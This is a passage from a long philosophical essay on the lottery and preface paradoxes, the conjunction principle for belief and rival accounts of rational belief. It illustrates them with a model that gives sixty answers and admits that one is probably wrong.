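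Other rules can lose all of a conclusion's probability in one step. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can conclude that Tweety very probably flies. If they add that Tweety is a penguin, the probability of that conclusion drops to almost zero. *Monotony*, the rule that a conclusion still follows when premises are added, is safe in deductive logic. But Makinson points out that unless a conclusion is certain, some addition to the premises will reduce its probability to zero, however probable it was before. Joining two statements that are each more than 50% probable never produces a conjunction with zero probability.

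Makinson calls a rule *sum-sound* if the doubt in its conclusion never exceeds the sum of the doubts in its premises, whatever the probabilities are. Ordinary probabilistic soundness is stricter, because it requires that the doubt in the conclusion never exceed the largest doubt in any one premise. Conjunction fails the stricter standard but is sum-sound. Monotony has only one premise, so the two standards are the same for it, and it fails both. Makinson traces sum-soundness to George Boole's work in 1854 and, for conditional probabilities, to a 1966 paper by Adams. Makinson (2015) shows in *Lossy inference rules and their bounds* that the limit for conjunction is in a natural sense optimal.

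A reasoner can keep a running total of doubt by noting the doubt in each premise, adding the doubts whenever they join two statements, and leaving the total unchanged when they draw a conclusion from a single statement. The final total is the most doubt the conclusion can have.

Kyburg applies this to statistical tests. Suppose a scientist rejects two hypotheses, each at the 0.01 level, and treats each rejection as a belief with a probability of 0.99. The probability that both hypotheses are false is then at least 0.98. It is 0.9801 if the tests are independent, so independence adds almost nothing when there are only two statements. On Kyburg's account of how stakes set the threshold, the scientist can rely on either rejection alone for decisions at odds of up to about 100:1, but on both together only up to about 50:1.

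Edgington uses the same point to argue that belief must come in degrees. Joining two beliefs is nearly always harmless, but joining a million can be disastrous. Someone who recognises only belief, disbelief and neither cannot explain the difference, because each step looks exactly like the one before. They could limit how many beliefs anyone may join, but any reason for choosing one limit over another would come from the doubts that their account leaves out.

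### Conditions that restore the rule

Joining statements sometimes loses no certainty. If one statement entails another, their conjunction is exactly as probable as the stronger of the two. If several statements are equally probable and can be wrong only together, their conjunction is as probable as each of them. In other cases, a person can limit the loss in advance. To guarantee that a conjunction of sixty statements has a probability of at least 0.95, they can require a credence of at least 1 − 0.05/60, or about 0.9992, in each statement.

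Under Choh Man Teng's proposal, as Kyburg describes it, a person may accept a new statement only if it is probable enough *given* everything they have already accepted. In a lottery with 100 tickets and a threshold of 0.95, the first ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so they accept that it will lose. Given that, the second has a 98/99 chance of losing, so they accept that too. They can continue until 19 tickets remain, when the chance that the next will lose is 18/19, just under 0.95.

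The resulting beliefs are consistent, and the person can join them freely. But by then the person has accepted that 81 particular tickets will all lose, which has a probability of only 0.19. This commits them to believing that the winner is among the other 19 tickets, and Kyburg objects that a different order would have left a different 19. Limiting the total doubt instead would stop the process after five tickets, when the conjunction has a probability of exactly 0.95. That controls the overall chance of error, but the choice of those five tickets is still arbitrary.

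### When an inconsistency can stay

Even with these limits on joining beliefs, the lottery beliefs and the author's beliefs each remain inconsistent as a set. Critics worry that tolerating this would let people ignore any conflict in their beliefs, or infer anything from them. Makinson agrees that the danger is real for someone who applies all of classical logic to enough of their beliefs at once. Someone who never joins beliefs avoids the danger but gives up many useful conclusions. Joining beliefs while accounting for the lost certainty allows more of those conclusions, at a calculable risk.

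He suggests two criteria for tolerating a known inconsistency, and both must be met. The inconsistency must involve many beliefs, and removing it must have serious drawbacks. Strictly speaking, the smallest inconsistent subset must be large, because adding a thousand unrelated beliefs to a contradictory pair doesn't make the pair any more acceptable.

Makinson sees no principled place to draw the line between large and small sets of beliefs. He compares the problem to choosing a significance level in statistics and observes that Kyburg's example would be less convincing with a dozen tickets than with a million. For beliefs with a known threshold, the test for credences gives a minimum size for a tolerable inconsistent set. If each belief has a credence above 0.95 and twenty or fewer of them are inconsistent, the credences are incoherent and the inconsistency can never be tolerated. For larger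 sets, we can use Makinson's comparison of disadvantages to decide whether to tolerate it.

This minimum is a problem for Kyburg's example of the bookcase boards. With six boards, there are five judgements that two boards are equal in length and one that two are unequal, and they can't all be true. A person with coherent credences therefore can't give all six judgements a credence above 5/6. They can act on any one of them when little is at stake, but being 95% sure of every judgement would require a longer row.

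Makinson recommends that an author who expects mistakes in a text keep rechecking it for as long as the time and effort are bearable, rather than drop the admission or cut the text. Each round of checking finds fewer errors than the last, and at some point the author could put the time to better use elsewhere.

Makinson argues that suspending judgement about every lottery ticket can also do harm. For example, if a friend is spending far too much on lottery tickets, someone who suspends judgement about whether those tickets will lose may say nothing and hope the friend wins before going bankrupt.

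The model's answers pass the size test, since their smallest inconsistent subset has sixty-one members. Some answers take more work to repair than others. Asking the model again is easy, but it may only repeat a mistake. Measuring how often it gives up correct answers under pushback takes an experiment. A developer with the resources to run that experiment should do so and correct the model's answer about pushback if it is wrong, even though the other fifty-nine answers would remain uncertain.

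## Keeping closure by believing less

Most philosophers have tried to prevent the lottery inconsistency instead of tolerating it. Douven reports that philosophers first responded to the paradox by abandoning the conjunction principle, but that most came to think this gave up too much. They reject Kyburg's other premise, that high probability is enough for belief. On their view, someone who is 99.9999% confident that ticket 7 will lose may still have no right to believe it. Kelp, in *Lotteries and justification*, argues that any satisfactory solution must reject this premise, because versions of the paradox arise even without the conjunction principle.

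It is hard to exclude the lottery beliefs while keeping the ordinary ones. People believe that a shop is open because a neighbour told them, and neighbours are wrong far more often than one time in a million. Requiring a higher probability would exclude the belief about the shop before the lottery beliefs, so the extra condition has to concern something other than the level of probability.

### Competing statements

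In 1975 Keith Lehrer proposed that a statement should be believed only if it is more probable than each of its competitors. The competitors of "ticket 7 will lose" must include "ticket 8 will lose" and the same statement about every other ticket, since these statements can't all be true if one ticket must win. In a fair lottery they are all equally probable, so a model following Lehrer's rule would withhold "ticket 7 will lose".

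Kyburg replies with a biased lottery, in which each ticket has a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. Ticket 1 has the worst chance, so we may believe that it will lose. Once ticket 1 is ruled out, ticket 2 has the worst chance of those left, so we may believe that it will lose too. This continues until we believe that the last ticket will win. If there are a million tickets and the bias is small, that ticket's chance is barely better than one in a million. The resulting beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, but at least one of them is almost certainly false.

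In his reply, Kyburg assumes that each accepted statement becomes settled before the next comparison. A defender of Lehrer could instead compare all the statements once, using only the original evidence. Only "ticket 1 will lose" would then be accepted. That avoids the absurd conclusion, but a model would affirm that ticket 1 will lose and not that ticket 2 will lose, even if their chances differed by less than one in a billion.

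In John Pollock's solution, evidence provides reasons that other reasons can defeat. His principle of *collective defeat* applies to a *minimal inconsistent set*, which becomes consistent if any one member is removed. If the reasons for all its members are equally good and independent, none is justified. In the lottery, the statements that the other 999,999 tickets will lose, together with the fact that one ticket wins, entail that ticket 7 will win. This argument is as good as the reason for thinking that ticket 7 will lose, so neither conclusion is justified. The same reasoning applies to every ticket. A model following this principle could still give the probability that ticket 7 will lose, but it could not affirm that the ticket will lose.

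Collective defeat could rule out far too many beliefs. Doerpmund (2013) points out in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* that the preface case has nearly the same structure as the lottery, so an author who expected a mistake in a book could no longer believe anything in it. The same problem would arise in automated reasoning. A system that has drawn more than a thousand conclusions, with an average probability of 99.9%, has good reason to think that at least one is wrong, and collective defeat would then require it to give up all of them.

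Pollock answers that the two cases differ. Learning that one ticket loses makes the other tickets more likely to win, whereas confirming one statement in a book makes it less likely that the book contains an error. The same is true of the model with the sixty answers. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one answer is wrong is about 0.954, but this falls to 0.05 given that fifty-nine of the answers are right. The closing remark therefore can't be combined with fifty-nine answers to argue against the sixtieth, because assuming those answers are right removes the support for the remark. Pollock concludes that the author can believe every statement in the book and should drop the admission of error.

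Lehrer gives similar advice for a different reason. He argues that anyone who accepts that one of their beliefs is false gives up the chance of accepting every truth and rejecting every falsehood. He allows that other policies may be equally rational.

On this advice, the model should keep its sixty answers and delete the closing remark. That would make its report worse, because the developer would lose a well-supported warning to expect a mistake.

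Doerpmund also shows that Pollock's reasoning can go wrong in a lottery. Suppose a million-ticket lottery has a 99% chance of having a winning ticket. Given that 999,999 particular tickets lose, the chance that the remaining one wins is only about 1 in 10,000, because the draw then very probably has no winner. The belief that some ticket will win loses its support just as the author's admission did, which leaves the reasoner free to conclude that every ticket will lose, even though the probability of that is only 1%. Kyburg adds that the paradox still arises in many real lotteries where the tickets are independent of one another, so dependence between tickets can't be its source.

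### Why formal conditions collapse

Under Sharon Ryan's 1996 proposal, as Douven and Williamson state it in *Generalizing the lottery paradox*, a statement loses its support if it belongs to a set whose members are each probable enough for belief but whose conjunction is not. The lottery statements form such a set, but so do three independent answers that each have a probability of 0.95, if the threshold is 0.9, because their conjunction has a probability of 0.857. A model following this rule could affirm none of the three answers.

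Douven and Williamson prove that the problem is more general and also affects a proposal Douven made in 2002. They take any belief that falls short of certainty, such as the model's belief that it can translate Finnish, and add a fair lottery with a hundred tickets. For each ticket, they form a statement like "either I can't translate Finnish or ticket 1 will lose". Each statement has a probability of at least 0.99, because each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. The belief about Finnish and the hundred statements together imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the rules of the lottery.

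The belief about Finnish is also essential to this inconsistency, because if it is false, all hundred statements are true. It therefore belongs to a minimal inconsistent set of highly probable statements, and Pollock's condition removes it, as do Ryan's and Douven's. The lottery has nothing to do with Finnish, and with a large enough lottery, these conditions remove any other uncertain belief in the same way.

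Douven and Williamson show that the rule lets too much through if it is amended to count a set against its members only when they make one another less probable, as lottery tickets do. For example, at a threshold of 0.94 the model's sixty answers and its closing remark are all probable enough for belief, and if the errors are independent, the answers don't count against one another. The amended rule then keeps all sixty-one statements, and the conjunction principle joins them into a contradiction.

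Their general theorem covers every sufficient condition for belief that uses only logic and probability. Suppose someone rolls a fair hundred-sided die, and "the number is at most 95" meets such a condition. Swapping the roles of 1 and 100 gives "the number is 100 or between 2 and 95", which has the same probability and logical properties, so it must also meet the condition. Swapping 100 with each of the other numbers up to 95 produces more statements that meet it. Each of them excludes a different number, and the original statement excludes 96 to 100. The conjunction principle requires believing all of these statements together, but together they rule out every number on the die.

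A condition of this kind therefore either admits only statements with a probability of 1 or leads to a contradiction. Allowing people to join beliefs only when the result is consistent doesn't help much, because they could still end up believing that the die will show one particular number, which has a probability of 0.01.

The proof assumes a finite number of equally likely possibilities, though Douven and Williamson show that something almost as bad follows in infinite cases. They answer the objection that this assumption is artificial by saying that a good solution should at least work in simple cases. That seems right, since the lottery itself is a simple case. Their result does not rule out conditions that draw on something besides logic and probability. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, argues against them that a purely probabilistic condition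 can still explain why lottery beliefs lack justification, but also argues for rejecting the conjunction principle for justified beliefs.

### Statistical evidence and explanation

Dana Nelkin's solution lies outside the scope of the theorem because it concerns the kind of evidence a person has. In her chapter of Douven's collection, she argues that it is never rational to believe something solely because it has a high statistical probability. She believes that she will be in Munich next month, although airlines cancel flights and a volcano could ground every plane in Europe. This belief is more likely to be false than a given lottery ticket is to win. But her evidence includes her own intentions and a receipt for the flight, while the only evidence about the ticket is the odds.

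Nelkin's explanation starts from the idea that rationality is a guide to truth. A person who believes something on purely statistical grounds can't suppose a causal or explanatory connection between the belief and the fact that would make it true. For example, the owner of ticket 7 would have exactly the same evidence if it were going to win.

Courts seem to draw a similar distinction. Ochoa Echeverria compares a claim that a base rate makes 90% likely with the same claim supported by an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable. Courts would normally hold someone liable on the eyewitness's evidence but not on the base rate alone.

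Under Nelkin's thesis, a model should give the odds that ticket 7 will lose instead of asserting that it will. Similarly, when reporting on itself, a model that knows only that it gets 97% of arithmetic questions right should report that figure instead of affirming "my answer to this question is right". If it has worked through the calculation, it has other grounds and may be able to affirm the answer.

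Nelkin's thesis doesn't protect the conjunction principle in every case. Suppose a careful colleague reads an author's manuscript, finds a definite mistake and then forgets where it was. The author's belief that the book contains a mistake rests on testimony, as many ordinary beliefs do. The author also has good non-statistical evidence for each statement in the book. The thesis gives no reason to drop any of these beliefs, yet they can't all be true.

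Martin Smith's *normic support* guarantees closure. Evidence gives a statement normic support if it would take a special explanation for the statement to be false despite the evidence. If ticket 7 wins, nothing needs explaining, because some ticket had to win. But if a shop is closed although a neighbour said it was open, there must be an explanation, such as a lie or a change in its hours. Ochoa Echeverria considers normic support the only suitable condition among the leading non-probabilistic ones.

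Closure holds because normic support depends on what is true in all sufficiently normal circumstances. If two statements are each true in all of those circumstances, so is their conjunction. The same reasoning applies to sixty statements. If an error in any of the model's answers would need a special explanation, the model may affirm that all sixty are right, even if the probability of that is only 0.046. So although Smith's condition rules out the lottery beliefs, it allows some very improbable conjunctions.

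### Permission to believe

Thomas Kroedel accepts that a person can be justified in believing that ticket 7 will lose. He keeps a version of the conjunction principle by interpreting justification as permission. Being permitted to do each of several things doesn't always mean being permitted to do them all, just as a guest may be free to take any one of the last four slices of cake but not all four. Similarly, a person is permitted to believe of any one ticket that it will lose, but not to believe this of every ticket at once.

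On Kroedel's view, the conjunction principle is that anyone who may hold two beliefs *together* may also believe their conjunction. This is weaker than the principle Kyburg attacked, which applied to beliefs justified separately. Douven and Williamson's theorem relies on the stronger principle, so it doesn't apply to Kroedel's view.

A model following Kroedel could assert "ticket 7 will lose" if asked only about ticket 7, but if asked about all the tickets, it would have to stop making such assertions at some point. If the conjunction of its lottery beliefs has to be at least 99% probable, it may hold at most 10,000 of the million beliefs together. Nothing determines which 10,000, so Kyburg's charge of arbitrariness applies again. The model also can't keep count across conversations, so if a developer asks about each ticket in a separate conversation, it could give a million answers that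 are each permissible but that nobody may hold together.

A more basic objection is that people sometimes *ought* to believe what their evidence supports. A doctor who studies a clear test result and forms no opinion about the diagnosis has made a mistake. If paying close attention to a highly probable statement can oblige someone to believe it, then someone who considers every lottery ticket ought to believe of each that it will lose. Unlike permissions, obligations to hold each belief combine into an obligation to hold them all, so the paradox returns. To avoid this, Kroedel would have to deny that anyone is ever obliged to believe something uncertain, or explain why the obligation doesn't extend to lottery tickets.

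### Beliefs that survive new information

Hannes Leitgeb's *stability theory* requires a belief to stay probable when a person learns something new. Their credence in the strongest proposition they believe, the one that entails all their other beliefs, must stay above one half whatever they learn, as long as the new information is compatible with that proposition. When there are finitely many possibilities, this means that each possibility the proposition allows must be more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together.

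Suppose a model identifying the language of a short text gives a credence of 0.6 to Finnish, 0.3 to Estonian, 0.07 to Karelian and 0.03 to Veps. "Finnish or Estonian" passes the test because Estonian, the less probable of the two, has a credence of 0.3, which is more than the combined 0.1 for Karelian and Veps. If Finnish were ruled out, the model's credence in "Finnish or Estonian" would be 0.3 out of 0.4, or 0.75. "Finnish" and "not Veps" also pass.

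Each of these propositions corresponds to a range of acceptance thresholds. The table shows what happens if the model believes every proposition whose probability reaches a given threshold.

| Threshold | Strongest belief | Closed under conjunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | Finnish | Yes |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.7 | None | No |
| Above 0.7, up to 0.9 | Finnish or Estonian | Yes |
| Above 0.9, up to 0.93 | None | No |
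| Above 0.93, up to 0.97 | Not Veps | Yes |
| Above 0.97 | Certainties only | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.92, for example, the model would believe "not Karelian" (0.93) and "not Veps" (0.97) but not their conjunction, "Finnish or Estonian" (0.9). Leitgeb keeps closure by allowing only thresholds at which this doesn't happen. The threshold then has to fit a person's credences, so they can't follow Kyburg's proposal to set it from the stakes alone.

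In a fair lottery with a million possible winners, no uncertain proposition passes the test, because any such proposition excludes at least one ticket that is as likely to win as each ticket it allows. The model therefore can't assert "ticket 7 will lose". But if it considers only whether ticket 7 wins or loses, losing is far more probable, and the model can assert it. The answer to "Will ticket 7 lose?" depends on whether the model is also distinguishing between the other tickets. Douven describes this dependence on context as the theory's drawback and notes that Leitgeb has looked for ways to reduce it.

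The problem also affects ordinary beliefs. Suppose a Finnish text would come from one of twenty equally likely books, and the model treats each book as a separate possibility. Each book then has a probability of 0.03, the same as Veps, and the model can no longer believe even "not Veps", although its credences about the language haven't changed.

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly propose a rule under which a person rejects a possibility if the ratio of the highest probability to its own exceeds some fixed threshold, and believes that the truth lies among the rest. At a threshold of 5:1, the model rejects Karelian and Veps, because Finnish is about 9 times as probable as the first and 20 times as probable as the second, so it believes "Finnish or Estonian". Closure holds automatically, since all its beliefs follow from this one.

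The rule is *geometric*. With three possibilities, every assignment of credences is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. An ordinary threshold divides the triangle with lines parallel to its sides. Lin and Kelly use lines through its corners, along which the odds between two possibilities stay the same. This suits learning, because ruling out one possibility doesn't change the odds between the others. If the model learns that the text isn't Estonian, the odds of Finnish against Karelian are still about 9:1, so the model now believes "Finnish". In Douven's collection, Kelly and Lin argue that beliefs and credences should change together in this way, and that several well-known rules based on probability thresholds can't be extended to achieve it.

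In the lottery, the odds between any two tickets are 1:1, so a model following the rule doesn't rule out any ticket as the winner and does not assert "ticket 7 will lose". If the only two possibilities are that ticket 7 loses or wins, the odds are 999,999:1 and the model asserts the statement, as under Leitgeb's theory.

Dividing the possibilities more finely causes a worse problem here. If the model treats the twenty Finnish books separately, Estonian becomes the most probable single possibility, at 0.3, and is ten times as probable as each book. At a ratio of 5:1, the model rejects Veps and every Finnish book, so it believes "Estonian or Karelian", which has a probability of 0.37. Much as in Kyburg's objection to Lehrer, comparing possibilities one at a time has led to an improbable conclusion. With these twenty-three possibilities, a ratio of at least 22:1 would guarantee that the belief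 is more probable than not, but a finer division would require a higher ratio.

If the model instead divides all four languages into cases with a probability of 0.01 each, Leitgeb's theory and Lin and Kelly's rule let it believe only what it is certain of, as Douven and Williamson's theorem requires. Both rules allow uncertain beliefs only when some possibilities are more probable than others. Anyone who uses either rule to judge a model's answers must therefore know which possibilities the model was distinguishing when it answered. Two answers that rely on different divisions can violate closure even if the model followed the rule both times.

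### Asserting that a ticket will lose

Even if someone is entitled to believe that ticket 7 will lose, there is a separate argument that they shouldn't flatly assert it. If you told a friend "Your ticket didn't win" before the results were out, the friend would assume you had inside information, and might reasonably be annoyed to learn you were relying only on the odds. Timothy Williamson uses cases like this in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) to argue that people should assert only what they know.

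According to Ochoa Echeverria, philosophers widely agree that nobody knows from the odds alone that a ticket will lose. People keep their tickets until they hear the results. A radio announcement can give them that knowledge, even if announcers misread numbers more often than a given ticket wins. Douven notes, however, that the public often doesn't share the intuitions philosophers appeal to, and that John Turri's experiments found that people's judgements about knowing a ticket is a loser depend on the type of information involved.

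The argument is stronger for assertion than for belief. The friend may only be complaining that the remark misleadingly suggested inside information, which is a fault in the assertion rather than the belief. "Your ticket almost certainly didn't win" conveys the same evidence without that suggestion.

This affects how an evaluator should interpret stated beliefs. If a model asserts only what it knows, its refusal to say "ticket 7 will lose" is not evidence that it has low credence in that statement. It can consistently decline to assert that any particular ticket will lose while giving each a 99.9999% chance of losing. Similarly, the self-report "I'm 95% confident that I can translate Finnish" commits the model to less than "I can translate Finnish", so an evaluator who records both as "yes" loses a distinction the model may have intended. A question that allows only "yes" or "no" is worse,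 because it forces the model either to assert more than it knows or to seem to doubt something it is almost certain of.

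## Whether reasoning needs closure

Philosophers who keep closure despite its drawbacks usually do so because they think reasoning would break down without it. Mark Kaplan has defended closure on such grounds since 1981.

### The force of a deductive argument

Dellsén imagines an author whose critic shows that several claims in her book jointly entail a controversial conclusion. She could accept the conclusion or give up one of the claims. It would be outrageous for her to answer that she stands by every claim but isn't committed to the conclusion, and worse to add that she believes the conclusion is false. Yet if people may believe premises one at a time and reject what they jointly entail, both answers seem open to her.

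Talbott (2005), reviewing David Christensen's 2004 book *Putting Logic in its Place*, calls this argument for closure the "Argument Argument". Christensen replies that deduction constrains credences instead of outright beliefs. A person's credence in a conclusion must be at least as high as their credence in the conjunction of the premises. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in each of three independent claims that together entail a conclusion. Her credence that all three are true is then 0.729, so her credence that the conclusion is false can't exceed 0.271, which is far too low for belief. An argument from a few well-supported premises keeps its force because the combined doubt about them is small.

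Dellsén objects that this works only for short arguments. With 22 independent premises at 0.9 each, the probability that all of them are true is below 0.1, so someone could believe every premise and also believe that the conclusion is false. Dellsén finds it implausible that an argument should lose its force at some "magic" number of premises. But each premise lowers the probability that all of them are true by a tenth, and the change at the twenty-second looks sudden only because of the threshold. An argument from 22 historical claims, each with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, is weak, while a mathematical proof that uses 22 lemmas keeps its force because the lemmas are practically certain.

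His other objection is harder to answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the author may believe two independent premises with a credence of 0.94 in each, but her credence in their conjunction is only about 0.88. Christensen's reply therefore doesn't explain why she would be committed to believing even so simple a consequence. It does commit her to a credence of about 0.88, though. If she had given the conclusion a credence of 0.3 before she met the critic, she would have to raise it a long way or become less sure of a premise, even though the argument wouldn't oblige her to affirm the conclusion outright.

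Closure also explains less about arguments than its defenders suggest. *A Case Against Closure* (Olin 2005) gives an example in which Cynthia has announced that she will watch television all Wednesday evening, and someone justifiably believes her. If she does watch all evening, there won't be a power cut that evening. But Cynthia's plans are no evidence about the power supply, which the believer was already taking for granted. Closure requires only that the believer be justified in accepting the conclusion, whatever the source of that justification. So closure can hold even where an argument gives its conclusion no support, and something other than closure must explain the support that good arguments give.

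One can also reason with conjunctions without adopting the principle in full. *Reasoning without the Conjunction Closure* describes a method based on levels of confidence, which can be defined from probabilities, and uses a simulation to compare its error rate with that of closure. Prakken, who works on formal models of argument, has designed a system that keeps restricted forms of closure. It never accepts two statements that directly contradict each other, but it can accept three or more that are inconsistent only when taken together.

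### Saying A, saying B and refusing "A and B"

Someone who says "Anna is at home" and "Ben is at home" but refuses to say "Anna and Ben are both at home" seems to take back part of what they said. The philosopher Simon Evnine defends the principle behind this reaction in *Epistemic Dimensions of Personhood*, where he argues that conjoining one's rational beliefs is both rational and necessary for counting as a person.

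Requiring beliefs to be closed under conjunction seems too strong for long lists. Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, quotes John Williams's 1987 objection that a person who can keep only a few ideas in mind at once might believe each of a long series of statements and yet be unable to understand their conjunction. Nobody could take in the conjunction of everything they believe, and that doesn't make them any less a person.

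Kaplan (1996) defines belief in terms of assertion. A person believes P if they would rather assert P than deny it or say nothing when their only aim is to assert the truth about P. Belief in this sense isn't a state of high confidence. Kaplan agrees that an author would be irrational to feel highly confident that a long book contains no mistakes, but holds that the author should still be prepared to believe it.

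Dellsén replies that it is odd to claim to believe something while having almost no confidence in it or refusing to bet on it at even odds. Christensen extends the point with an imagined historian, Professor X, who knows that every earlier book in his field contained errors. X thinks that two of his colleagues check details more carefully than he does, and he expects reviewers to find errors in their new books. Closure still requires him to believe that his own new book has none.

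A society then offers a large cash prize for any work of history in which nobody finds an error within a year of publication. By closure, X must believe he will win. If he acts on that belief, he should turn down a good deal on a used car, because he will soon be able to afford the car of his dreams. Kaplan can say that X believes all this without being confident of it, but then X's beliefs are no guide to whether he should buy the used car.

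The sense that a speaker is taking something back has a simpler explanation. If the speaker is 95% sure that Anna is at home and 95% sure that Ben is, they must be at least 90% sure that both are. Refusing to say that both are at home suggests that they were less sure than they sounded, or that they have reason to think Anna and Ben are never in together. This suggestion weakens as the number of claims grows. An author who admits that a book of a thousand claims contains a mistake gives readers little new reason to doubt any particular claim.

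### What a proof of inconsistency shows

Defenders of closure also worry that giving it up would weaken criticism of inconsistent beliefs. A lawyer who shows that three of a witness's answers can't all be true expects the witness to withdraw one of them. But if inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable, the witness could apparently reply that lottery ticket holders have them too.

Richard Foley, who gave the Lockean thesis its name, answers that such a proof matters when it shows which belief is weak. Suppose the witness is 95% sure that a shop opens every weekday, 95% sure that the day in question was a Tuesday, and 60% sure that the shop stayed shut all that day. These can't all be true, so coherence requires the witness's doubts about them to add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 50%. If the witness stands by the first two answers, they can be at most 10% sure of the third.

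By contrast, the model with sixty answers at 95% has doubts that already add up to about 3, including its small doubt about its closing remark. Proving that the sixty-one statements conflict therefore gives it no reason to change any credence, and the proof doesn't identify a weak answer. The witness, like the tennis fan with two favourites, can't use the ticket-holder's excuse.

Someone might avoid the inconsistency by never admitting to a mistake. Olin is somewhat sympathetic to this, because she doubts that past errors justify believing that there are present ones. Tea-leaf readers have often been wrong, but today's tea leaves are surely not evidence for any claim about the future, including the claim that one of today's predictions is false. Her comparison is less convincing when the error rate is known. If 5% of a model's answers have been wrong and its errors are independent, at least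 one of its next sixty answers of the same kind will very probably be wrong.

Olin's case against closure doesn't depend on that dispute. Suppose a person justifiably believes each item on a list and knows that the list contains all of their beliefs about ordinary matters. By closure, they would be justified in believing that all of those beliefs are true. Olin thinks that believing this would be immodest, and that the person should at least suspend judgement. Suspending judgement violates closure without making the person's beliefs inconsistent. Hardly anybody could know that they had a complete list of their beliefs, as Olin concedes, but a list of sixty answers is easier to survey.

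### Coherence in place of closure

Christensen replaces closure with probabilistic coherence. Coherence parallels the familiar demands of logic by requiring a credence of 1 in "P or not P", a credence of 0 in "P and not P", and at least as much credence in a statement as in anything that entails it. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen gives the example of believing both that he will eat Italian sausages tonight and that the sun will set tonight, while being much surer of the sunset. He argues that logic should apply to such differences in confidence too. If it is a flaw to believe P and disbelieve "P or Q", then being more confident of P than of "P or Q" looks like the same kind of flaw.

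The traditional argument for coherence uses bets. An example is the system that gave a credence of 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to its not being supported. If it treated these credences as fair prices, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is supported, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. It would spend $1.30 and get back $1. Bookmakers rarely exploit people this way, so Christensen treats the sure loss as a symptom of the underlying fault, which is that the two credences imply prices that can't both be fair.

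Another argument is based only on accuracy, not bets. One common measure penalises each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If the claim is supported, the credences of 0.7 and 0.6 have a total penalty of 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. If it isn't, the penalty is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have penalties of 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower in both cases. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are.

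Daoust (2020) distinguishes two readings of this result. Joyce takes it to establish that people ought to be coherent. On a weaker reading, it only rules out incoherent credences and doesn't recommend any particular replacement. The difference matters because switching from credences of 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.9 would make them coherent but raise the penalty from 0.45 to 1.62 if the claim is supported.

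Talbott thinks Christensen's complaint about closure also applies to coherence. No human being has perfectly coherent credences, just as no historian writes a perfect book. A psychologist who knew all the evidence that people break the rules of probability, but insisted that his own credences always obeyed them, would be as absurd as a Professor X who boasted of having written a book without errors.

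Full coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth. Talbott's example is the trillionth digit of pi, which is 2. A coherent reasoner who knew the definition of pi would be certain of this, but a sensible person who hasn't looked it up gives each of the ten digits about the same credence. Similarly, after a colleague found an error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles could reasonably be less sure of the theorem than of the premises of his new proof. Coherence forbids this if the premises entail the theorem.

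These examples are good reasons not to hold any real reasoner to full coherence. They don't favour closure under all logical consequences, which is just as impossible to achieve. Talbott mentions a more modest standard, which forbids only violations of the probability laws that someone could derive in a few simple steps. Under it, credences of 0.7 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation would still be a fault, but ignorance about pi wouldn't be.

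### An inconsistent set with the best score

Outright beliefs can also be judged by their accuracy. The title character of *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She gains R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and scores nothing for propositions she doesn't believe. A set of beliefs is faulty if some other set would score at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one.

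Suppose a fair lottery has three tickets and one winner, R is 1, and W is 1.5. The table compares five sets of beliefs, all of which include the certainty that one ticket will win.

| What she believes about the tickets | Score if ticket 1 wins | Score if ticket 2 wins | Score if ticket 3 wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket 1 will lose | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.17 |
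| Ticket 3 will win, so tickets 1 and 2 will lose | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Of each ticket, that it will lose | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Of each ticket, that it will lose, and everything that follows from these beliefs together | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The fourth set is inconsistent, but whichever ticket wins, it contains three truths and one falsehood, so it beats suspending judgement. If she closed it under conjunction and logical consequence, she would believe all eight propositions that can be formed from the three outcomes, including the contradiction. Whichever ticket won, four of the eight would be false.

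No other set scores at least as well as the fourth in every case and better in at least one. A belief with probability p adds Rp − W(1 − p) to the expected score, which is positive exactly when p is greater than W/(R + W), or 0.6 here. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 2/3 and qualifies, but "ticket 1 will win" has a probability of 1/3 and doesn't. The fourth set contains every proposition above the threshold and none below it, so it has the highest possible expected score. A set that improved on it in this way would have a higher expected score, which is impossible.

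The result depends on how bad it is to be wrong. If W were 3, the threshold would be 0.75. The fourth set would then always score 0, and suspending judgement would always score 1.

Easwaran's method still rules out some inconsistencies. If someone believes both P and not-P, exactly one of the beliefs is true, so the pair always loses points when W is greater than R. Believing P without believing something P entails is also a fault, because replacing the first belief with the second can only help. Easwaran keeps closure under the consequences of single statements and the ban on contradictory pairs, but allows larger sets of beliefs to conflict. He and Branden Fitelson defend this position more fully in a joint paper.

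If R is 1 and W is 9, the threshold is 0.9, and each of the model's sixty answers adds 0.5 to the expected score. If the errors are independent, saying that at least one answer is wrong adds about 0.54, while saying that all sixty are right subtracts about 8.5.

Easwaran and Christensen disagree about which attitude is basic. Christensen applies the rules of rationality to credences, whereas Easwaran treats beliefs as the real states and uses a probability function only to show that a set of beliefs is good. Different probability functions can show this for the same set, so someone can defend their beliefs this way without having exact credences.

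### What defenders of closure still hold

Kaplan would reject the way Easwaran counts. He thinks beliefs make up a story about how the world is, and people judge a new belief by how it fits the story so far. Jonathan Roorda, whom Dellsén quotes, contrasts a gambler with a storyteller. Nobody expects a gambler's bets to be consistent with one another, but a storyteller mustn't contradict what follows from the earlier chapters. An inconsistent set of beliefs can't be a true story, even if it contains many truths.

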